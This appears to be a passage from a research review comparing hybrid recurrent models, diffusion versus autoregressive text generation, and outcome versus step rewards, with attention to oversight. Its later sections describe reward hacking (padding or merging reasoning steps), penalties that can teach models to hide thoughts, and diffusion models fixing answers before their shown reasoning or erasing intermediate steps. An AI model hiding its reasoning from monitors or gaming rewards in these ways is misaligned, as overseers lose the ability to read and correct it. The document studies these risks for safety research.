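OLMo Hybrid's layers allow the second kind of update. Merrill and colleagues prove that such a hybrid can solve problems that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone, such as following a program that swaps variables and then uses one of them to look up an item in a long list. When they trained small models on this task, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew.

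This doesn't yet explain why a hybrid should be better at ordinary text. For that, they extend an existing theory in which predicting language consists of a great many separate tasks, a few common and most rare. A network learns a task once it has seen enough examples. If the design can represent the task exactly, T examples are enough. Otherwise the network has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table, which takes a larger number, T′. Suppose that a fraction ε of tasks is of this harder kind, and that the network eventually learns them equally well. The data coefficient then grows by the factor

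B_ε/B_0 = 1 + ε·((T′/T)^β − 1)

With β at 0.22, B would rise by 13% if one task in thirteen were hard enough to need 100 times as many examples. That is about the difference Merrill and colleagues measured between the transformer and the hybrid. The one-in-thirteen and 100-fold figures are only illustrative, and they warn against relying on the theory's exact numbers. The theory's more useful prediction is that expressive power changes the coefficients but not the exponents, so a transformer's disadvantage would stay steady rather than grow.

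Expressive power is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mamba-2 cannot do this kind of state tracking, yet Bae and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrids beat their transformer. Kimi Delta Attention cannot swap entries in a single update either. A swap needs an update matrix with a negative eigenvalue, and *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows that Kimi Delta Attention's update matrix has only positive ones. The AliceAI developers still lowered their loss by about 0.02 when they replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

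### The best mixture

Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of one-billion-parameter model with the same compute. Two were hybrids, with roughly one part attention to five parts Mamba-2. One hybrid alternated whole layers of attention and Mamba-2, and the other ran the two side by side within some layers.

| Design | Loss | Average accuracy | Memory at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0% | 256 MiB |
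| Transformer with mostly sliding-window layers | 2.724 | 53.8% | 63 MiB |
| Mamba-2 | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13 MiB |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0% | 43 MiB |
| Hybrid, side by side | 2.709 | 54.9% | 38 MiB |

The alternating hybrid's loss is 1.2% lower than the plain transformer's, which is equivalent to about 25% more compute by the rough conversion that Qiu and colleagues use. But its loss is only 0.3% lower than the sliding-window transformer's, equivalent to about 6% more compute. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from mixing short-range with long-range layers, which doesn't require recurrence. OLMo Hybrid had a much larger lead over a similar sliding-window transformer. This may be because its layers are more expressive, but the two experiments also differ in model size, data and training length.

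A few attention layers are enough to improve a state-space model. With equal data, Bae and colleagues got a loss of 2.758 from pure Mamba-2 and 2.725 from an even split between attention and Mamba-2 layers, the best ratio they tried. A single attention layer among thirteen lowered the loss to 2.741, about half of the improvement. They recommend an even split for quality and about one attention layer to five Mamba-2 layers for a balance of quality and efficiency. They advise against putting attention first, which made their hybrids worse than either pure design. Merrill and colleagues got their best results at larger sizes with one attention layer in four, but their hybrids with one in two and one in eight also beat the transformer.

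The two teams got different results for Mamba-2. Merrill and colleagues found that hybrids built from it did worse than the transformer at every size. Their pure Mamba-2 models did so badly that the set-up was probably at fault. At 1 billion parameters, the error measure was 2.39, against 0.68 for the transformer. Lahoti and colleagues found almost no difference in perplexity between pure Mamba-2 and the transformer, 10.47 against 10.51.

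### Which models are hybrids

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026. Five of them (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.8) contain recurrent layers. The other six, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M3, use only attention, often in forms that limit how many earlier tokens each token draws on. All eleven can look up earlier tokens directly, so none is a pure state-space model.

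The developers themselves report similar proportions, about three to one. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, report three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer in all three Qwen models. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. AliceAI's developers also chose a three-to-one ratio.

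Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can come close to the frontier. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth out of 580 models, just behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot also said that training it was about 2.5 times as efficient as training the previous model. But *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the company credited several changes together, including better data, so the figure does not measure what the recurrent layers contributed.

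The trend has exceptions. MiniMax released a hybrid with recurrent layers, went back to full attention, and then adopted a mixture of full and restricted attention. It is unclear whether the leading closed models follow the trend, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly not published their architectures.

Developers who publish are increasingly combining transformers and state-space models, so they now decide how much of each to use rather than which one. The same could happen with other pairs of designs. If one design in a pair were safer, a developer could then choose how much of it to keep instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

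### What the choice changes for oversight

There is little sign so far that either attention or recurrence is much safer than the other. Attention may make it easier to work out what a network is computing from its internal numbers, which is the aim of interpretability research. Researchers can inspect attention weights directly to see which earlier tokens a layer drew on. A recurrent layer blends earlier tokens into its state and keeps no such record. In OLMo Hybrid, researchers would have attention weights for only a quarter of the layers.

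The rest of the network is much the same as in a transformer, so methods that examine the numbers passing between layers could still apply, though it is uncertain how well they would work. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares families of models that differ in their recurrent layers and in their share of attention. This is the right kind of experiment, but it studies unusually large internal values, which is much simpler than detecting whether a model is deceiving its users.

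Choosing one of today's hybrids over a transformer should make little difference to opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation outside readable text. A hybrid's recurrent state changes thousands of times without the model writing anything about those changes. But in the linear layers these hybrids use, each update depends on the current token's input to the layer and not on the state, so a computer can combine 16,384 updates in 14 rounds. Attention needs about as many rounds of pairwise addition to sum the values of that many tokens. Merrill and colleagues likewise conclude that hybrids remain about as parallel as transformers.

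One small exception is that a hybrid like OLMo Hybrid can track a long series of swaps internally, whereas a transformer would have to write down some of the intermediate positions. A nonlinear recurrent layer, like the one in an LSTM, would be much more concerning, because its updates cannot be combined into fewer steps and every token could add another hidden step.

Hybrids may help oversight a little. They reduce the compute needed for long written reasoning, so developers save less compute by moving that reasoning somewhere nobody can read it. Merrill and colleagues estimate that generating the text for a large reinforcement learning run, at 32,000 tokens per attempt, would take 41,900 GPU-hours with the hybrid and 73,800 with Olmo 3, provided that the software optimisation stays on.

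## Autoregressive and diffusion text generation

An autoregressive model cannot change a word it has already written, whereas a diffusion language model repeatedly refines a whole block of text, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Diffusion is faster for a single user but takes far more compute to train. It can also finalize a conclusion before the reasoning that appears above it.

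### One sentence through both methods

Both methods can use the same transformer. They differ in which tokens the network can see and which ones it has to predict.

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text of L tokens into a chain of next-token predictions:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_L | x_1, …, x_(L−1))

For "She flew to New York", an autoregressive model predicts "She", then "flew" given "She", then "to" given "She flew", and so on. During training it makes all five predictions in one pass, because the whole sentence is already available, but it needs five passes to generate the sentence.

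Masked diffusion, the most common kind of text diffusion, trains the network to fill in blanks. For each training text, the program does three things:

1. It draws a masking ratio r at random between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token with probability r.
3. It has the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

The training loss is

Loss = −E[ (1/r) · Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens) ]

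where the sum covers the hidden positions and E is the average over random ratios and masks. Suppose that r is 0.4 and the program hides "flew" and "York". The network sees "She ___ to New ___", and its loss is −2.5 · (log p(flew) + log p(York)). The factor 1/r makes up for the smaller number of predictions when the program hides only a few tokens.

To generate the sentence, the model starts with five blanks. It predicts all five at once but keeps only the most probable predictions, perhaps "She" and "to". On the second pass it adds "flew" and "New", and on the third "York", so it needs three passes instead of five. It could fill every blank in one pass, but it would choose each token independently of the others. If it gave New York and Los Angeles equal probability, half of the results would be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Fewer passes make generation faster but usually make the text worse.

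Other diffusion models start from random tokens instead of blanks. They can replace any token on a later pass, whereas a standard masked model keeps each token it fills in.

### Why diffusion is fast for one user

A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory on every pass. An autoregressive model serving one user generates a single token per pass, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A diffusion model processes a whole block of tokens per pass.

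DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model that Google released in June 2026, generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that it usually needs 12 to 16 passes per block, so it produces 16 to 21 tokens per pass. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, the model generates 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for the autoregressive Gemma 4 model of the same size. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, measured at least 500 tokens per second on an Nvidia-hosted service.

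The speed-up of 3.7 times is much smaller than the number of tokens per pass would suggest, partly because each pass takes longer. Both models use only about 3.8 billion of their 25 billion parameters for each token, and those parameters differ between tokens, so a pass over 256 tokens probably has to fetch many more parameters than a pass over one.

DiffusionGemma's advantage can disappear in a busy data centre. When many people use an autoregressive model at once, the chip fetches the parameters once and produces the next token for every user, so it has little idle capacity left. DiffusionGemma still processes each position 12 to 16 times, while an autoregressive model processes it once. The Decoder reports that Google acknowledges this can make DiffusionGemma more expensive to run.

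If a diffusion model makes as many passes as there are tokens, the extra computation grows quickly with the length of the text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that such a model needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive model for a 16-token text, and about 4,700 times as much for 4,096 tokens.

### How much more compute training takes

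In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained autoregressive models and three kinds of diffusion model on the same data, using five compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the best result.

| Method | Compute needed to match the autoregressive loss |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, standard objective | about 16 times |
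| Masked diffusion, simpler objective | about 14 times |
| Duo, which starts from random tokens | about 23 times |
| Eso-LM, which can reuse stored keys and values | about 32 times |

The simpler objective drops the factor 1/r. This factor is very large when r is close to zero, so a text with almost nothing hidden can change the parameters greatly and erratically. Giving every hidden token the same weight makes training steadier and uses about 12% less compute.

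The loss curves had similar slopes for diffusion and autoregressive models, so the compute multiplier seems to stay roughly constant over this 17-fold range of budgets. That meets the first of the four conditions for comparable scaling, but a 14-fold multiplier fails the second. Matching a $1 billion autoregressive training run with diffusion would cost $14 billion. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because the team used the same learning rates for every method.

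There are two plausible reasons for a large gap. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an autoregressive model always predicts the next token from those before it. A diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens in any order, which is harder. It also learns only from the tokens hidden during training, on average half of each text, while an autoregressive model learns from every token.

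The way researchers measure loss may exaggerate the gap. Calculating the exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text is impractical, so they calculate an upper limit on its loss. How close this limit is to the true loss depends on the kind of diffusion. Sahoo and colleagues therefore warn against using perplexity to choose between diffusion families. For example, Duo has worse perplexity than masked diffusion but needs fewer passes to produce good text.

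They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens. After further training on school mathematics problems, Duo solved 65.8% of a test set, the autoregressive model 62.9%, masked diffusion 58.8% and Eso-LM 33.4%. All four wrote their answers one token at a time, so Duo scored higher but was no faster. The autoregressive model scored highest on all six tests of common sense and reading comprehension, often by a wide margin. On a set of simple science questions it scored 72.7%, while Duo, the best of the diffusion models, scored 53.4%. Perplexity was a poor guide to how the diffusion models ranked against each other, but it did reflect the overall advantage of autoregressive training.

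### When there is too little text

These comparisons assume the developer has plenty of new text. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked whether diffusion needs 16 times as much compute, or just 16 times as many training examples, which could include repeats. They trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, going through the same text up to 800 times.

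After one pass through 100 million unique tokens, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. The autoregressive model reached its best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then began to overfit, learning details of the training text that didn't help with new text. The diffusion model was still improving after 500 passes, when its loss was 3.55.

To describe the value of repetition, they used an existing formula for the effective amount of data:

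D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(n−1)/R))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, n is the number of times the model trains on them, and R measures how slowly repetition loses its value. The estimated R is about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. As n grows, D′ approaches (1 + R)·U, so an autoregressive model can get at most about 32 times as much from a text as from training on it once, while a diffusion model can get about 500 times as much.

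From the two fitted scaling laws, Prabhudesai and colleagues derived the amount of compute at which diffusion catches up:

C_crit = 2.12 × 10^1.956 × U^2.174 ≈ 192 · U^2.174

Doubling the amount of unique text raises this crossover point about 4.5 times.

| Unique tokens | Crossover according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.7×10^19 FLOPs |
| 10 billion | 1.1×10^24 FLOPs |
| 6 trillion | 1.2×10^30 FLOPs |

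The last row uses the amount of text in OLMo Hybrid's training run. Its crossover is more than 100,000 times the 10^25 FLOPs that Chen and colleagues give for a modern pretraining run. If the formula held at that scale, diffusion would not catch up on general text any time soon. But the formula comes from experiments with at most 100 million unique tokens, so both lower rows are long extrapolations.

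Some evidence suggests that the formula puts the crossover too late. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 epochs. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, each run used about 1.5×10^22 FLOPs, roughly a seventieth of the formula's crossover point. The diffusion model still overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests, early in training on some and near the end on others. However, Prabhudesai and colleagues compared losses, while this crossover was in test scores, which can keep improving after a model's loss has started to rise.

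Ni and colleagues also varied the conditions one at a time. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive models later when there was more unique text or better text, and earlier when the models were larger. With one-billion-parameter models and 96 billion training tokens in total, diffusion overtook with 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, but not with many more. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion models eventually overfitted too, and they needed over 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

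Most of diffusion's advantage probably comes from training on the same text in many different ways, since each new set of hidden tokens gives the network a new prediction task. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on 16 different orderings of each text, its loss came close to diffusion's. Developers who run short of text might therefore get much of the benefit without giving up autoregressive generation.

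For now, the crossover matters most in fields with little data, such as clinical records, robot logs and less common programming languages. It could matter more widely if compute keeps growing faster than the supply of text. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that developers may use up the public stock of human-written text by 2028.

### DiffusionGemma and Mercury 3

DiffusionGemma scores lower than the same-size Gemma 4 on every quality test in Google's launch chart. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* gives these results:

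| Test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 88.3 |

NVIDIA also lists one exception outside the chart, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. DiffusionGemma scored 11.0 on it without tools, and Gemma 4 scored 8.7. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), still recommends Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

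Google made DiffusionGemma by training a finished autoregressive model further for diffusion, according to arxiviq's account of *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. The model therefore doesn't show how well diffusion pretraining works at this size. But the approach suggests that a developer could avoid the 14-fold training penalty by pretraining an autoregressive model and converting it afterwards, accepting some loss of quality in return for speed.

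The start-up Inception has gone furthest in selling text diffusion models. Its Mercury 3, released in October 2026, generates 1,068 tokens per second and has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests while running four to eight times faster. Both rivals are small models built for speed. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, describes the model as comparable to Luna and Haiku (quoted in Constantin, *Inception's Mercury 3*, 2026).

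Inception concludes that the scaling laws behind autoregressive models hold for diffusion too. That agrees with the similar slopes Sahoo and colleagues found, but two methods can have the same slope while one needs 14 times as much compute. We would need to know how much compute went into Mercury 3 and into an autoregressive model of equal ability to tell whether Inception has closed this compute gap. Mercury 3 does show that a diffusion model can compete in the part of the market where speed matters most.

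### Different strengths at equal running cost

In *Task-Dependent Inference-Compute Scaling Frontiers*, presented at ICML in 2026, Khalil and Kundu compared autoregressive and diffusion text generation with the same amount of inference compute. They used the autoregressive Qwen2.5 family and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

On constraint-satisfaction tasks, where all parts of an answer have to fit together, the diffusion models reached 98.7% with more compute, while the autoregressive models levelled off at about 31%. On school mathematics problems, the autoregressive models reached 97.1% and were more than ten times as compute-efficient. A constraint task counted as solved if any one of several attempts was right, whereas for a mathematics problem the model's most common answer had to be right. The constraint-task results therefore matter most where a program can check the answers.

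Order matters in problems like sudoku, where an early entry can depend on cells that come later. An autoregressive model has to commit to that entry before reaching those cells. Diffusion doesn't automatically solve the problem. In one of Google's examples, the standard DiffusionGemma got 31 cells wrong, while a version with extra training on sudoku got them all right.

Autoregressive models can also gain part of this strength. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) found that diffusion models benefit from predicting positions they are not about to fill. Removing these extra predictions made generation faster but less accurate. Training autoregressive models to predict several future tokens at once substantially improved their performance on tasks that need planning ahead.

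### What a reviewer can read

DiffusionGemma writes a long answer as a series of 256-token blocks and cannot change a block after finishing it. Its reasoning therefore passes through readable text between blocks, as in an autoregressive model. The concern is about the reasoning within each block.

A simple masked model such as LLaDA passes only tokens from one draft to the next, so a reviewer could save and read every draft. DiffusionGemma also passes on a list of numbers for each position. The list is an average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted toward likelier tokens, so the model can keep considering several candidates at once.

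How much hidden computation this allows depends on whether these lists count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculate that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if they don't and 1.1 times if they do. The higher figure assumes 48 passes per block, about three times the usual number. Redwood Research treats the lists as unreadable and includes DiffusionGemma, but not LLaDA, among the designs that greatly increase hidden depth.

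Engels and colleagues tested whether the lists are readable. When they removed the information about every candidate token with a probability below 3%, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on mathematics, science and coding tests. They then examined the remaining candidates, using 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first passes, more than 85% were the final token for that position, a final token from a nearby position, or a token similar to one of these. The drafts thus seem to consist mostly of guesses at the final text, although the rest could still contain information a reviewer would want.

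A diffusion model's final text can leave out a step its reasoning depended on. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A reviewer would have to look at the intermediate drafts to see the digit. An autoregressive model could do the same calculation internally, but it couldn't write the digit down and then erase it.

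A diffusion model can fix its answer before the reasoning printed above it, so the order of the text can mislead readers. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) recorded when diffusion models fixed each token. When LLaDA-8B had 512 positions for a competition mathematics problem, it fixed its final answer before most of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses, so much of that reasoning could not have influenced the answer. The pattern was much weaker with 1,024 positions, and Dream, another diffusion model, usually fixed its answer after the reasoning.

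Yeom and colleagues then restricted LLaDA-8B to filling positions close to the leftmost blank. Its accuracy rose by 8.1 percentage points with 512 positions, without extra passes. In this case the order that was easier to follow also worked better, so there was no monitorability tax. But LLaDA was filling about one position per pass, and the restriction might be a bigger drawback in a system that fills many at once to save time.

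Developers also have a reason to settle on answers early, because it makes generation faster. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B often had the correct answer by halfway through their passes. Its method fills in all the remaining text at once as soon as the model is confident, which cuts the number of passes by a factor of up to 3.4. However, any explanation that the model fills in at that last step is a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

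An autoregressive model can also reach an answer internally before it writes its reasoning, without its text showing this. A developer can at least check a diffusion model's saved drafts to see when the answer appeared. But a monitor that reads all 12 to 16 drafts must process 12 to 16 times as much text.

In the most direct tests so far, Engels and colleagues measured how well a monitor could work out what influenced a model's behaviour from its output. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even without the drafts, which is reassuring. But the reasoning in these tests ran over many blocks, where DiffusionGemma works much like an autoregressive model. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on reasoning that fits inside one block.

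The result may also depend on how Google trained this model. Redwood Research suspects that diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning. Engels and colleagues likewise warn that heavy training on outcome rewards, or much longer blocks, could make later models' reasoning harder to read.

### Which method wins under which constraint

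Autoregressive training works much better than diffusion when compute is scarce and text is plentiful. Diffusion works better when text is scarce and the developer has enough compute to train on it hundreds of times. Diffusion also gives users a shorter wait (lower latency) when a chip serves one person or a few. On a busy server, autoregressive models are usually cheaper to run.

The developers of the largest general-purpose models are mostly limited by compute. Autoregressive generation needs less compute than diffusion, so they have good reason to stay with it whatever they think about safety. It is probably also slightly easier to oversee, so their choice is little evidence of whether they would accept a less efficient method to make oversight easier.

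That could change if training text runs short or if customers demand much faster agents. Developers would then have to decide how long to make the blocks. A block of one token is ordinary autoregressive generation, while a block of several thousand could contain a whole argument that the model revises out of sight. Short blocks would preserve regular points at which the reasoning has to pass through finished text, but they would give up some of the speed.

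## Rewarding outcomes or rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a model for reaching the right result, for taking good steps on the way, or both. Outcome rewards usually cost less when a program can check the result. Step rewards can make written reasoning sounder, but strong penalties for bad thoughts can train a model to hide them.

### One solution scored in two ways

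*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas. The outcome reward is

R_out = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

A process reward adds up a score for each of the T steps:

R_proc = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

Here r_t is the score for step t, given the problem and the steps before it. Suppose that the problem is to find 16/64 of 20, and a model writes this solution:

1. Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
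2. A quarter of 20 is 5.

The answer is right, but cancelling digits is not a valid method. It works for 16/64 by coincidence and would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The outcome reward is 1, the highest possible. If a valid step scores 1 and an invalid step scores 0, the process reward is 0 + 1 = 1 out of a possible 2.

A common training algorithm for reasoning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. It then compares the reward R for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

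A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four attempts are right, A is +1 for those two and −1 for the others. With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same A. Training therefore reinforces the cancelled sixes as strongly as the correct multiplication that follows. It also penalizes the good steps in an attempt that goes wrong at the end. Accurate step scores would fix both problems.

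Step scores can come from human labellers, from a program, or from a process reward model, which is a network trained to predict whether each step is correct. They can also come from Monte Carlo scoring, in which the model finishes the solution several times from each step and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. Monte Carlo scores are a more detailed kind of outcome reward. They would give a high score to the cancelled sixes, because 1/4 is the right value and the model can easily get from there to 5. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a step can lead to a correct answer without being correct.

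### Three practices that share a name

Researchers use "process supervision" or similar terms for three practices that have different effects on safety:

- **Step checking** scores each step of the reasoning for accuracy. The cancelled sixes would lose marks.
- **Plan approval** rewards an action if an overseer thinks it is a good idea. How the action turns out makes no difference to the reward.
- **Thought penalties** lower the reward when a monitor finds something bad in the chain of thought, such as an intention to cheat.

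Most research on performance concerns step checking, while the strongest safety argument concerns plan approval. Evidence for one of these practices is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### OpenAI's step-by-step study

In 2023, step checking looked like the better method on both performance and safety. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, then used the labels to train a process reward model from GPT-4. They scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. A solution whose three steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would score 0.16, so one doubtful step was enough to give a solution a low score.

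A separate model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Its advantage on the competition-style problems grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

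Safer methods often perform somewhat worse, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, because process supervision was easier for people to follow and also performed better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using about eight times as much training compute.

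The two large reward models had different training data, which made the comparison less fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore also trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The small models trained on step labels still performed better. However, they mention an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues in which the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics.

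The larger limitation is that the reward models only ranked finished solutions and were not used in reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. Ranking is a much easier test for a reward model, because in reinforcement learning the model keeps searching for text that scores well and can find some that is incorrect.

### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train its R1 models by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the right format. With these rewards alone, a preliminary model called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

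DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps. It had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two further reasons DeepSeek gave for abandoning process reward models: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

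*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of this hacking. When training added up the scores of all the steps, the model wrote more steps of general thinking and fewer solution steps that could be wrong. When another scoring rule penalised responses with more steps, the model learned to put everything into a single, extremely long step, which defeated the purpose of checking step by step. The remedy was to add an automatically checked outcome reward, but when the researchers doubled the process rewards in this mixture, training still collapsed after 365 training steps.

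DeepSeek's experience was therefore mainly evidence against learned judges of reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off between outcome rewards, which give little detail but are hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, and process reward models, which give more detail but can be biased or wrong. Step rewards might still do better if their scores were reliable.

### How much information an outcome contains

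Learning from outcomes can take more examples than learning from step scores, because an outcome reward does not show which step of a failed twenty-step solution was to blame. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this disadvantage is fairly limited under certain conditions.

They assume that every step has a true reward and that a developer sees only the total for each attempt. The developer looks for the step-reward function whose totals best match the data, and then uses it to fill in the missing step scores. Any method that learns from step scores can now use the data. The theorem limits how wrong the filled-in scores can be when the developer uses them to estimate the value of a new strategy. With high probability, and up to a constant factor,

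error ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

- H is the number of steps.
- C measures coverage: the largest factor by which the new strategy takes any particular step, in any particular situation, more often than the strategy that produced the data.
- M is the number of candidate step-reward functions.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- n is the number of recorded attempts.

The important term is C, because it compares single steps rather than whole attempts. If a new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to choose the right move at each of twenty steps, it is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to produce the complete sequence. If the theorem required data covering complete sequences, the amount needed could grow exponentially with the number of steps. Data that cover the single steps can be enough even when they contain very few complete examples of the new strategy.

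The result depends on three assumptions: the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the data cover the steps that the new strategy will take. The cancelled sixes violate the first assumption if we want step rewards to measure validity, because the outcome was perfect even though one step was wrong. The bound is also loose. For a fixed error, the data it requires grow with the cube of the number of steps, H³, so doubling the steps requires eight times as much data. The bound rules out an exponential disadvantage, but the actual difference could still be 10% or tenfold.

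Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps probably comes from the training algorithms. They also prove that when a developer can check results, a step's advantage, meaning how much the step improves the expected result, can serve as an ideal process reward. Monte Carlo scoring estimates the advantage but takes extra compute.

### The cost of sampled step scores

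Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured the extra tokens that step rewards require. They cut each solution at five points, had the model write up to four continuations from each point, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of success. After the same number of training updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with these Monte Carlo scores was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with outcome rewards alone.

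But with four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of the tokens the model generated. For the same number of tokens, outcome-only training could make 584 updates and Monte Carlo training only 50. The ranking reversed once the comparison included these tokens.

| Continuations per cut | Accuracy relative to outcome-only, equal tokens | Accuracy relative to outcome-only, equal training time |
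|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

The difference is smaller at equal training time because chips can generate many continuations at once, and the model does not train on them.

These comparisons stopped when the Monte Carlo runs had used up their tokens, so the team also trained with four kinds of step reward for as long as outcome-only training took to use the same number of tokens. None beat outcome-only training, and the two closest trailed it by 1.1 points. One of these, which used a single continuation per cut, caught up after about 1.25 times the training time. That is a small compute multiplier, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task. The version with four continuations, which uses more compute, did not catch up during its run. With equal tokens, its deficit was no smaller for larger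 models: 8.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 9.1 at 1.7 billion and 10.0 at 4 billion.

Tuning matters here as much as it does in pretraining. For one of their models, doubling the learning rate in outcome-only training raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

### Steps that a program can check

Step rewards look better when a program can check the steps directly, because the model does not have to generate continuations. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in chess. The researchers first trained models to write their analysis in a fixed format, listing candidate moves, likely lines of play and each side's chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted these claims and compared them with a strong chess engine's analysis. The reward combined the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims, giving more weight to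 the kinds of claim the model was getting wrong.

They also ran a similar experiment with school mathematics, in which a program checked the arithmetic. In the table, reasoning counts as consistent if the final answer agrees with the model's own analysis.

| Task and model | Reward | Correct answers | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Outcome only | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Outcome and steps | 53.6% | 97.8% |
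| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome and steps | 54.5% | 98.5% |
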